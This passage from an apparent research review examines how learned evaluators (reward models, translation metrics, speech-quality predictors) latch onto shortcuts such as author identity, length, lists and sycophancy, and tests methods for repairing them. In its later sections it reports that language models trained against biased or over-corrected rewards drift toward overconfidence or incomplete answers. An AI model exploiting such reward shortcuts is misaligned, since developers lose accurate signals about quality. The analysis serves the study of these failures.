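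Author identity makes the largest contribution in all three cases, and Verhoeven and colleagues call it the strongest determinant. In the last column, however, author identity on its own explains almost none of the variation in memorisation, while the strength of the person's preference explains about a fifth. The importance of author identity therefore seems to depend on its combination with other features, such as which answer won. All the features together explain 39% of the variance.

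A preference for certain authors is also partly justified. The reward models ranked the 21 authors much as people did, with a Kendall correlation of 0.81 to 0.85 (the measure compares the order of every pair and runs from −1 to 1). A rule that favours the better author is therefore often right, but it fails when a weaker author writes the better answer. The style correlations that Fein and colleagues found in other reward models could likewise reflect a shortcut, real differences in quality, or both.

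In COMMUNITY, where author identity is constant, the strength of preference mattered most and information about the user came second. Much of the user effect came from people with at most a secondary education. The reward models did much worse on these users' pairs when those pairs were held out, although the models were never given anyone's education level. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics, but about nine in ten had joined in a second wave of recruitment, intended to include more people with less education. They conclude that the models had learned an artifact of how the dataset was collected. But almost everyone in that wave had little education, so the data cannot separate an effect of the wave from an effect of education.

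The study did not test reward models on answers from unseen author models. Verhoeven and colleagues divided the data by user, so no user's preferences appeared on both sides of a split, but answers by the same 21 models could. The results therefore show how reward models perform when new users judge answers by familiar authors. An author bonus should still help in that case, but it could fail on answers by a new model. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks hold out author models or groups of users.

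Their reward models were also small. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters, by training added weights equal to about 2% of that number. To study memorisation, they trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy was best after one. A reduced replication on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave strongly correlated results and nearly the same order of importance, but it is weak evidence about much larger models. Each held-out probability is an average over only five reward models, so it is noisy. The Shapley values explain the small network's predictions, not the reward models' internal workings, and Verhoeven and colleagues state that the associations are not causal.

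### Preferences that survive a paraphrase

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each with two answers by Gemini 3 Flash, one written to follow criteria that matter to a particular user and the other to avoid them. To check whether reward models were choosing by surface style, Ma and colleagues had another language model, Qwen2.5 32B, rewrite every answer with the same meaning but different words and sentence structure.

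The preferences of six reward models barely changed. Their accuracy shifted by −2.1 to +0.8 percentage points, within the margin of error of about three points. The models do not seem to have depended on the exact wording of these answers.

This does not contradict the result for PRISM. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, and another single model rewrote both, so any bonus for the author would have applied equally to both answers, before and after the paraphrase. The check could only detect a preference for some stylistic difference between the two kinds of answer. The answers did differ in style, since simple classifiers that used only the frequencies of words like "the" and "of", or only measures such as length and punctuation, identified the preferred answer 61% to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues take these figures as evidence that style is an unreliable guide, but the reward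 models scored only 60% to 68% in the paraphrase check. The classifiers had an advantage because they were trained on the benchmark, so the similar scores do not show that the reward models used the same cues.

The check's accuracies before paraphrasing also differ from the paper's main results. One Skywork model scores 62.0% in the check but averages 68.5% over the same three subject areas in the main table. The check may have used different items or settings. That would not matter much for comparing accuracy before and after paraphrasing, but it makes the small shifts harder to interpret.

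A direct test of author identity would need pairs of answers written by two different models. A developer could have one model paraphrase both answers, which would remove much of each author's style. If the reward model then preferred the usually stronger author less often, while people's preferences stayed the same, the original style had probably been affecting the reward.

### Why agreement can fall without a shortcut

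When an evaluator agrees less with people on a new source, the cause may be the ratings rather than the evaluator. Suppose true quality has variance V, each listener's rating contains an independent error with variance N, and k listeners rate each item. Then

measured correlation = correlation with true quality × √( V / (V + N/k) )

According to *Leveraging LLMs for Scalable Non-intrusive Speech Quality Assessment* (2025), a speech recording typically has three to eight ratings. If an evaluator's correlation with true quality is 0.9, V is 0.25 and N is 1, the measured correlation is 0.73 with eight ratings per recording and 0.59 with three. An evaluator that is equally good on both datasets would therefore seem a fifth less accurate on the one with three ratings per recording.

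A narrower range of quality has a similar effect. If the evaluator's score equals true quality plus an independent error with variance S, its correlation with true quality is √(V/(V + S)), where V is the variance of true quality in the dataset. With S = 0.25, this is 0.89 on a dataset where V is 1, but 0.62 on one where V is 0.16. The mean squared error is 0.25 in both cases, but the items in the second dataset are harder to rank because they are closer in quality.

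New content can also be difficult for reasons unrelated to any shortcut, such as unfamiliar vocabulary. And a shortcut can still work on a new source that resembles the old ones, as when Verma split the fake-news corpus by date and the publishers' habits stayed the same. A held-out-source result therefore needs a comparison. One option is to check whether performance drops as much for a second method that has never learned from ratings. Another is to measure how much people agree on the same items. Translation researchers have tried both.

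### Trained translation metrics on biomedical texts

By 2022, WMT's organisers were describing trained metrics as robust to different domains. But WMT often uses the same kinds of text from year to year, so the metrics were tested on text similar to their training data. Zouhar, Ding and colleagues tested this robustness on biomedical abstracts in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024). Linguists with medical experience marked the errors in translations by 21 systems, producing about 25,000 judgments in 11 language directions.

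Zouhar and colleagues recognised that correlations from different datasets are not directly comparable. They therefore measured each metric's lead over three older metrics, BLEU, chrF and TER, which compare a translation's words or characters with a reference and have no parameters trained on ratings. Averaging their published Kendall correlations by type of metric gives:

| Type of metric | WMT texts | Biomedical texts | Lead on WMT texts | Lead on biomedical texts |
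|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching (BLEU, chrF, TER) | 0.142 | 0.168 | – | – |
| Pretrained, not trained on ratings (Prism, BERTScore) | 0.184 | 0.245 | 0.043 | 0.077 |
| Prompted language model (GEMBA) | 0.251 | 0.166 | 0.109 | −0.002 |
| Trained on ratings (COMET and others) | 0.286 | 0.220 | 0.145 | 0.051 |

The metrics trained on ratings lost about two thirds of their lead, while the pretrained metrics not trained on ratings extended theirs. One would expect this if the trained metrics had learned something specific to WMT from its ratings.

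The size of the loss depends heavily on the baseline, however. BLEU's correlation rose from 0.134 to 0.213, but TER's fell from 0.140 to 0.100. Measured against BLEU alone, the trained metrics' lead almost disappears, falling from 0.15 to 0.01. Against TER alone, it falls only from 0.15 to 0.12. GEMBA is also awkward for the shortcut explanation, because it lost more than the trained metrics although its developers did not train it on WMT ratings. (Nobody outside OpenAI knows what data went into its underlying GPT model.)

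The distribution of quality differed too. In the biomedical data, 72% of the translated segments had no errors, compared with 45% in the WMT data. Two segments chosen at random would therefore both be error-free about 52% of the time in the biomedical data and 20% of the time in the WMT data, leaving fewer differences for a metric to detect in the biomedical data. However, the biomedical segments that contained errors had more serious ones.

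Zouhar and colleagues also retrained COMET with some of the biomedical ratings. Its correlation on the biomedical test set rose from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 ratings and to 0.328 with 6,000. Noise in the labels therefore did not cap the correlation at 0.287. But each language direction had only two to four annotators, so COMET may have improved partly by learning their habits rather than how to judge medical translations.

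Zouhar and colleagues also gave the language model underlying both COMET and BERTScore further training on biomedical text. This improved BERTScore but not COMET, and they conclude that the weakness comes from the stage at which COMET learns from ratings. A version of COMET still had the highest correlation of all the metrics on the biomedical texts, so returning to BLEU because of COMET's smaller lead would have meant using a worse metric.

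### Holding the annotators and systems fixed

In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) removed several of these differences between datasets. They took English sentences from WMT news, European Medicines Agency documents, and logs written by shift workers in pharmaceutical and chemical plants. The logs belong to a company, so they are unlikely to be in any model's training data. The same six systems translated all the sentences into German, Korean and Chinese, and within each language the same group of annotators judged all three sources. This produced about 18,800 annotations.

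The metrics initially looked robust when Schmidt and colleagues counted how often each one put two translations of the same sentence in the same order as a human annotator, with an allowance for ties. For translations into Chinese, metrics trained on ratings scored 0.60 on the news and 0.62 on the plant logs, while Remedy, a metric that learns from comparisons, scored 0.62 and 0.69. In most settings, the best metric agreed with an annotator almost as often as a second annotator did, and sometimes it agreed more often.

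Such close agreement says little if individual annotators are inconsistent. The German data had up to four annotators per sentence, which allowed Schmidt and colleagues to average out some of the inconsistency:

| Comparison | News (familiar) | Medicines agency (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with another | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Average of two annotators with average of two others | 0.66 | 0.63 |
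| Metric with one annotator | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Metric with average of four annotators | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Averaging the human ratings improved agreement between people by about the same amount on both sources, so the human noise was similar. But agreement between metrics and people improved by 0.06 on the news and only 0.03 on the unseen documents. The noise had therefore made the metrics' weakness on unseen documents look smaller than it was. Averaging the scores of four different metrics gave no meaningful improvement, which suggests that the metrics make many of the same mistakes.

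The difference was largest when they ranked whole translation systems, because averaging over many sentences removes most of the noise. On the plant logs, human annotators agreed with one another at 0.96, while metrics reached 0.78 to 0.83, or up to 0.87 in some settings. On the news, the metrics scored about 0.85 to 0.91, close to human agreement. The measure used here gives more weight to clear differences between systems, so these figures are not comparable with the sentence-level figures in the table.

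The gap on the plant logs is good evidence that noisy labels are not the whole explanation, since people agreed more on these texts than on the news. But six systems form only 15 pairs, so a gap of 0.16 amounts to two or three pairs in the wrong order. The gap also widened partly because human agreement rose. The logs had the worst translations, averaging 65 out of 100 against 84 for the news. Larger differences between the systems would make them easier for people to rank, but a good metric should have benefited too.

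### A penalty for unfamiliar text

Schmidt and colleagues also found an error that looks more like a source penalty. With all scores on a common scale, the metrics trained on ratings scored the plant logs an average of 0.37 standard deviations lower than people did. A version of the translation-only metric from Perrella and colleagues showed a similar shift, so the trained metrics' scores may have depended on how unusual the text looked instead of on its meaning.

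This comparison assumes that the annotators used the scale in the same way for all three sources. They may not have, because Cooper and Yamagishi's listening tests suggest that people who rate only poor items tend to become more generous. If the annotators did this with the logs, an accurate metric would seem too harsh. But GEMBA would then have seemed too harsh as well, and it showed no consistent shift in either direction, so the penalty probably comes mostly from the trained metrics.

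One of them, xCOMET, marks the words it classifies as errors, which makes the penalty visible. On the news, it marked 46% of the text that annotators had marked as wrong, and 27% of its marks were correct. On the plant logs, it marked 80% of that text, but only 23% of its marks were correct, because it marked large parts of sentences in which people saw one or two mistakes. Schmidt and colleagues also report that xCOMET's embeddings cluster by source more than by quality, and they interpret this as reliance on the source. The clusters alone cannot show that reliance, but the excess of marked errors is evidence about the metric's output.

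Some metrics also mis-scored particular translation systems, which are another kind of source. On the German translations of the medicines documents, annotators placed DeepL well above X-ALMA, an openly available model, but the trained metrics ranked X-ALMA first. The metrics had ranked the two correctly on the news. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the metrics and open systems such as X-ALMA may share training data. This explanation remains a guess, because they did not find the same preference in Korean or Chinese.

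A metric can also fail on new material because of a shortcut other than recognising the source. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) examines English translations of memes and cultural references in Russian subtitles. Three leading metrics tended to rank the translation methods in the reverse of a human judge's order, because they gave higher scores to literal renderings. Staying close to the original is a good sign in most news text, but often not in a joke. The study relies on one person's judgments. Hiding the dataset from the metric would not correct this mistake.

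### Speech-quality predictors in new listening tests

Early results for speech were encouraging. According to *MuQ-Eval* (2026), Cooper and colleagues found that fine-tuned speech encoders generalised well to other listening tests, although synthesis systems missing from the training data were especially hard to score. The 2022 VoiceMOS Challenge organisers also reported very high correlations on the Chinese track, where competitors had 136 rated recordings to train on.

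Recent tests on more distant material show larger losses. *ProxyMOS* (2026) compares eight public predictors on natural speech cleaned up by software and on synthetic Russian speech. One predictor's rank correlation was 0.77 on the first and 0.47 on the second, and no predictor was best on both. The two tests differ in language, kind of distortion and whether the speech was natural or synthetic, so it is unclear which of these caused the drop.

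Noisy labels may also have lowered the correlations. The Russian dataset has 11,500 quality ratings for 4,600 recordings, or about 2.5 each, which is below the usual range of three to eight. If the correlations were computed on individual recordings rather than system averages, even an excellent predictor would score well below 1. But the noise should affect all eight predictors, so it cannot easily explain why their ranking changed between the two tests.

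Duman and Dirik ran a larger test with 130,652 recordings from their 19 datasets. They held out five of the datasets one at a time and compared their predictors' results with those from a random split. The predictors did significantly better on recordings from familiar datasets. Fine-tuning a pretrained speech encoder on the ratings gave the best results on familiar datasets, but freezing the encoder and training only the layers above it gave more stable results on unseen ones.

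This result is consistent with a source shortcut, because a fine-tuned encoder can learn to amplify differences between datasets. But ordinary overfitting would produce the same result, and the layers above a frozen encoder can still use any source information it already contains. The gap between familiar and unseen datasets remained despite the size of the collection. One dataset of telephone speech supplies 45% of the recordings, so the collection is less varied than the number of datasets suggests.

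The loss of accuracy on unseen data was not always severe. On the URGENT 2024 test of speech-enhancement software, Duman and Dirik's frozen model had a mean squared error of 0.36, compared with 0.30 for established predictors suited to that kind of speech. These figures correspond to typical errors of 0.60 and 0.55 points on the usual five-point scale. The difference may not matter to a developer who only needs to separate bad recordings from good ones.

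More ratings can help if they add variety. *SA-SSL-MOS* (2026) finds that training first on a much larger rated dataset, and then on the small target dataset, substantially improves results on unseen data. The paper also adds a second branch that analyses high frequencies and was pretrained on a speech-quality collection called NISQA. The model with this branch did better than a simpler one on all the NISQA test sets, but this is a lenient test because the branch had already been trained on that collection. The simpler model did better on two Chinese datasets. The paper suggests this is because NISQA contains no Chinese, whereas the simpler model's encoder was originally trained on data that included it.

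A developer can also adapt a predictor with a few ratings from the new listening test. *How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences* (2026) distinguishes two ways of testing this. In the closed condition, the ratings used for adaptation cover the speakers and systems that the predictor will later score, while in the open condition they do not. The open condition is closer to practice, because developers usually want to evaluate a system that nobody has rated yet. It is also the better test for a source shortcut, because a predictor can do well in the closed condition by learning each system's average rating.

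## Whether training against shortcuts repairs the evaluator

A developer whose evaluator relies on a shortcut can add training data in which the shortcut fails, change the training loss, or separate the shortcut from the rest of the embedding. Researchers have tried all three on reward models, mostly for shortcuts such as length and formatting. The repaired models usually score higher on benchmarks, but this does not guarantee that a language model trained on their rewards will improve.

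### Adding pairs that make the shortcut lose

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features of chatbot answers: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. To measure bias toward each feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites keeps side effects of the rewriting from counting as bias. They collected human judgments on 100 pairs per feature.

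Four reward models trained on the same public data disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of these pairs. The training data partly explains the disagreement. For example, when only one of the two answers in a training pair contained a list, people had preferred that answer 65.5% of the time.

To repair the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They fine-tuned the reward models to prefer the original chosen answer to the altered one. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, and the average score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

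The effect varied widely between features. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. With 100 pairs per feature, the smaller changes could be due to chance. But Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, because the original models had favored lists about as often as people did and sycophancy less often. This is plausible, since the altered answer is always the rejected one in the new training pairs, which teaches the model to penalize the feature even if people are indifferent to it or like it.

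### How a tie lowers the weight on a style feature

Tie training aims to teach the evaluator that a shortcut feature doesn't matter. The developer takes pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in that feature, and labels each answer the winner half the time.

For example, suppose a reward model adds a bonus w to any answer with a bulleted list, and a tie consists of the same answer with and without the list. The content contributes equally to both rewards, so it cancels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability that the bulleted version wins is σ(w). If the label says that it won, a training step raises w in proportion to 1 − σ(w). If the label says that it lost, the step lowers w in proportion to σ(w). The average over the two labels is

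average change in w ∝ ½ · (1 − σ(w)) − ½ · σ(w) = ½ − σ(w)

This pushes w towards zero from either side, whereas a pair in which the bulleted version always loses keeps pushing it down:

| Bonus w | Predicted chance that the bulleted version wins | Push from a tie | Push if the bulleted version always loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0.80 | −0.30 | −0.80 |
| 0.69 | 0.67 | −0.17 | −0.67 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
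| −0.69 | 0.33 | +0.17 | −0.33 |

In the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues made, the winner usually has better content as well. Training on these pairs therefore pushes the model less as it assigns a higher probability to the right answer, but always in the same direction.

The original data also limits how much ties can reduce the bonus. Suppose people chose the bulleted answer in 80% of the original pairs and the model can predict their choices only from the bullets. After training with an equal number of ties added, the model gives the bulleted answer a 0.65 probability of being chosen, which corresponds to a bonus of 0.62. Replacing the ties with pairs in which the bulleted version always loses lowers the probability to 0.40 and turns the bonus into a penalty of 0.41. A real reward model can also explain some of the original choices by the content of the answers, so its bonus may fall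 below 0.62 with ties.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) train on the ties where the model's rewards for the two answers differ most, because a tie has no effect if the rewards are already equal, as the row for w = 0 shows. They test this selection with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same kind of loss, but bases the reward on how much more probable an answer has become than it was under the original model.

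In one task, a small Llama model recommended one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating largely determined the better choice, but seven other details, such as the age of the building, also predicted it in training. In the other task, the preferred answer was always the safer of two and usually contained more emojis. The tests reversed both correlations. On the hotel test, accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties. On the emoji test, it was 68.4% with selected ties, compared with 59.3% with random ones.

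This is a demanding test of whether the shortcut still works, but ties are easy to make here because the researchers had added the emojis themselves and could create a tie by deleting them. Length or writing style is harder to change without affecting quality. When a model relies on several related features, a tie can also increase its overall reliance on the shortcuts. The mathematical analysis by Moya and colleagues predicts this increase for some ties, and their simulations confirmed it for each of them.

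### Giving less weight to suspicious pairs

In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) leave the training pairs as they are and change how much each one counts. For each pair, they use simple rules to edit the chosen answer, for example by removing headings, repetition or flattering phrases. They then measure how these edits change the margin, which is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's:

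sensitivity = average change in margin + μ · (share of edits that reverse the preference)

weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

If the margin is 0.6 and two edits reduce it to 0.5 and 0.3, the average change is 0.2 and the pair gets a weight of 0.8. If the second edit reduces the margin to −0.1, the average change is 0.4 and the preference also reverses, so the weight is below 0.6. Such pairs still contribute to training, but fitting them with a shortcut reduces the training loss by less.

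Liu and colleagues trained reward models of two sizes on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, and tested them on three other benchmarks. RM-Bench varies the style of answers as well as their content, and its hard questions give the worse answer the more attractive presentation. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Test | 4B, ordinary training | 4B, reweighted | 8B, ordinary training | 8B, reweighted |
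|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 91.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 74.4 | 78.2 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 41.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 54.4 |
| RewardBench | 83.2 | 85.5 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 67.9 | 68.0 |

The largest gains were on the hard questions, as one would expect if the models had come to rely less on presentation. But guessing gives 50% on these questions, so the smaller model improved only from systematically wrong to no better than chance. The larger model also gained little on the other two benchmarks.

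The sensitivities have to be recalculated during training. When Liu and colleagues calculated them only once, before training, the smaller model's overall RM-Bench accuracy fell from 69.0% to 66.4%. Recalculating them throughout training raised it to 73.1%. An untrained reward model has not yet learned the shortcuts that the test is meant to detect, so using its early sensitivities can reduce the weight of useful pairs. In another experiment, they added the edited answers as extra training pairs, which lowered the average over the three benchmarks from 74.9% to 74.4% or 73.8%, depending on how heavily the extra pairs were weighted. This is compatible with the benefit that Bharadwaj and colleagues found, because they altered the rejected answer rather than the chosen one.

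### Penalising correlation with named features

In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) try to make the reward invariant to several features at once. Code measures simple features such as length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates others, such as sycophancy, from 0 to 10. Their loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(margin − λ₁ · K) + λ₂ · Σ (correlation between reward and feature j)²

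K is close to 1 when the two answers have similar features and close to 0 when their features differ. The first term therefore requires a slightly larger margin when the shortcuts cannot explain which answer people preferred. The second term penalises any correlation between rewards and features within a batch of training examples.

The term that encourages a larger margin has little effect at the settings used. Even with λ₁ at its highest value of 0.1, a pair with identical features and a margin of zero pushes the model only 5% harder than it would without this term. The correlation penalty discourages every correlation with the features, even though these include GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness, which a good reward model should correlate with.

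On RewardBench, the method scored 87.8, compared with 84.7 for an ordinary model of the same size. (The paper also prints a total of 83.6 for ordinary training, but the four category scores in that row average 84.7.) On RM-Bench, it scored 71.0 overall, compared with 70.1 for the best competing model. But on the hard questions it scored 46.9%, which is below chance, and that competitor scored 46.6%. The competing models had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new loss.

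Ye and colleagues also report that the correlations between reward and length, tone and sycophancy were close to zero on RM-Bench, while an ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. The effect thus carried over to a new benchmark, but pooled correlations like these can hide biases within prompts.

### Separating quality when the shortcut has a label

Other methods try to split the representation of an answer into a part about quality and a part about everything else, and calculate the reward from the quality part alone. This resembles domain-adversarial training, but these methods also keep the second part, so the encoder can store information there that the reward should not use.

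In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove when such a split is possible. They assume that hidden factors generate each prompt and answer, and that the developer has a label S for the shortcut, such as whether the answer contains a certain phrase. The factors that do not depend on S can then be recovered, up to a reversible transformation, under these conditions:

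- Different combinations of factors never produce the same text, so the text determines the factors.
- The quality factors have the same distribution whatever the value of S.
- Changing S changes the distribution of the shortcut factors in every respect that matters. For any event that depends on those factors, some two values of S must give it different probabilities.

Another version of the theorem needs no label but does need several human raters. It assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of some of the factors, that every rater uses all the quality factors, and that no shortcut factor influences every rater. If every rater likes long answers, the method cannot distinguish length from quality.

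The experiments cover only the version with a label. Ng and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses text and then reconstructs it, with a penalty that keeps one part of the compressed representation independent of S. In one dataset, they added "Yes, you are right." mostly to preferred answers. In another, the positive shoe reviews in training mentioned colour and the negative ones mentioned size. They then changed how strongly the shortcut predicted the label and recorded the lowest accuracy at any strength:

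| Reward model | Agreeing phrase | Colour or size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Ordinary, with an invariance penalty | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Separated factors | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random rewards | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The improvement is large, but much of it may come from the autoencoder rather than the separation. On the shoe reviews, a reward model that used both parts of the representation had a lowest accuracy of 0.55, and discarding the shortcut part raised this by only 0.05. The separation had a clearer effect on a direct measure of bias, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15. Even so, the repaired models are only moderately better than guessing in the worst case. The artificial shortcuts were also much easier to label than most real ones.

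### Separating quality without a label

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that splits an embedding into a quality part of 128 numbers and a nuisance part of 512, and calculates the reward from the quality part. The developer does not have to name a shortcut. The loss limits how much information each part carries and requires the two together to reconstruct the original embedding. An adversary is trained to predict human preferences from the nuisance part, while gradient reversal trains the encoder to make those predictions fail.

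This adversary removes signs of quality from the nuisance part, rather than shortcuts from the quality part. A shortcut also predicts preferences in the training data, so if the nuisance part contained one, the adversary would detect it and the encoder would learn to move it out. Training discourages keeping the shortcut in the quality part only through the limit on information there, and a simple shortcut carries little information. Yang and colleagues prove that the quality factors can be recovered under certain conditions on how the factors vary and what they predict. They acknowledge that recovering true causes from preference data alone remains an open problem in general.

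Even so, their method raised accuracy on comparisons from other mathematics datasets from 83.0% with an ordinary reward model to 85.6%, and on comparisons from other dialogue datasets from 59.7% to 62.3%. Its rewards also varied less with length than those of two methods that explicitly correct for it.

In a further test, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, the phrase appeared in 30% of both kinds of answer. Accuracy on the familiar dialogue dataset was 59.2% for the ordinary model and 70.6% for the factored one. A simpler model, which only limited the information in a single representation, reached 66.8%, so about two thirds of the improvement came without separating quality from nuisance. Much of the repair may come from a general restriction on what the model can represent, just as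 training against random labels accounted for some of the gains in the audio study.

### When pressure moves to another shortcut

A repair can remove one bias completely and still lead to worse answers. For example, suppose a reward model adds bonuses for length and confidence to a correct measure of quality, and a developer uses it to choose between two answers:

| Answer | Quality | Length bonus | Confidence bonus | Original reward | Reward without length bonus |
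|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and cautious | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Short and confident | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The original reward model scores the better answer higher because its two biases partly offset each other. Without the length bonus, the confidence bonus makes the worse answer score higher.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and produced an example of it in training. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with a Skywork reward model, subtracting a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 reward points for every 100 tokens. They repeated each setting four times. Between no penalty and the highest one, the average results changed as follows:

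| Measure | No length penalty | Highest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence for correct answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with open-ended questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. Neither sycophancy nor accuracy on a multiple-choice test changed. A developer who checked only answer length and the multiple-choice results would have considered the repair a success.

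The experiment does not show that the extra confidence caused the wrong answers. A model penalized for length may leave out steps that help it recall a fact, which would mean the penalty was too strong. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish such overcorrection from substitution, in which another unwanted feature also changes. Both may have happened in their experiment.

They also prove that developers cannot use scores on a fixed test set to tell a successful repair from either kind of failure, even if they know the true quality of every test answer. The proof describes four situations with the same reward model, repair and test set, but different starting language models. The test scores are the same in all four, but quality rises in two and falls or fails to improve in the others. The starting model matters because it determines which answers training can easily make more common. To tell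 the outcomes apart, developers have to use the repaired reward model to train a language model or select answers, then measure the quality of the resulting answers and any other features that might have changed.

Yang and colleagues' results show why this check is needed. On comparisons from the familiar mathematics datasets, the simpler model with limited information was nearly as accurate as an ordinary reward model, at 66.1% against 67.9%. But a language model trained on the simpler model's rewards began to produce incomplete solutions, often without the final answer in the required format. It solved only 48.0% of the problems, compared with 67.8% for one trained on the ordinary rewards. A language model trained on the factored reward model's rewards solved 74.0%, although accuracy alone would not reveal whether this training had also encouraged overconfidence.

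Lamparth and colleagues found similar problems when they retested published corrections. The length correction described earlier looked successful only on data pooled across prompts. When answers to the same prompt were compared on one benchmark, four of the five corrected reward models favoured shorter answers. In three of those four, this bias was stronger than the model's original length bias, whether that had been towards longer or shorter answers. On mathematics problems, the correction lowered the accuracy of one model's chosen answers by 3.6 points.

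In a survey of 30 studies of bias correction, Lamparth and colleagues found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Five show quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only when retested. Another 12 report better answers after training or selection but do not track the other features needed to rule it out, and the remaining 13 do not measure the quality of the resulting answers. Some of the repairs may still have worked, because the standard is strict. A change in any other unwanted feature counts against a repair, even if that feature becomes less common.

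### Which methods could work for source identity

Most repairs depend on knowing the shortcut beforehand, although they require different information about it:

| Repair | What the developer needs | Shortcuts tested |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the shortcut loses | A way to add the feature to an answer | Length, lists, jargon, sycophancy, vagueness |
| Ties | A way to change the feature without changing quality | Hotel details, emojis |
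| Reweighting | Rules that remove the feature | Length, formatting, verbosity, tone |
| Correlation penalty | A measurement of the feature in each answer | Length, tone, sycophancy |
| Separation with a label | A label for the feature in each answer | An agreeing phrase, colour or size |
| Separation without a label | No information about the feature | Length, an agreeing phrase |

None of these experiments tests source identity, and all of them use comparisons or choices between two labels, not numerical ratings like those used to train COMET or speech-quality predictors. The closest test on an evaluator trained on such ratings is Huang and colleagues' adversarial training against dataset names. It helped most clearly with production complexity, but the source remained easy to identify.

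Source identity is in one way easier to work with than length or tone, because a developer usually knows which dataset or author model each item came from. Methods that need only a label or measurement are therefore easy to apply. But a developer can't tell from the label which traces of the source the evaluator uses, or how to change them without affecting quality. To make a tie from two speech datasets, for instance, a developer would need recordings of equal quality, which requires ratings on a common scale. Rewriting a chatbot's answer in another model's style can also change its quality.

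The guarantee that Ng and colleagues prove for labelled shortcuts could in principle apply to source labels, but only if quality has the same distribution in every source. Where the distributions differ, the bounds on invariant embeddings apply, and the method will discard some information about quality. Their alternative uses several raters, but everyone in a listening test hears the same range of recordings. That range can shift all of their ratings, and the method would treat the shift as part of quality.

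Yang and colleagues' method needs no label, but its results provide little evidence about author identity. One language model wrote all the solutions in their tests on unfamiliar mathematics datasets, so any bonus for the author would have cancelled out. A better test would hold out author models, as Verhoeven and colleagues recommend, and include many pairs in which the usually weaker author wrote the better answer. If a repair improved accuracy on those pairs without lowering it on pairs by a single author, that would be good evidence that the reward model depended less on who wrote the answer.
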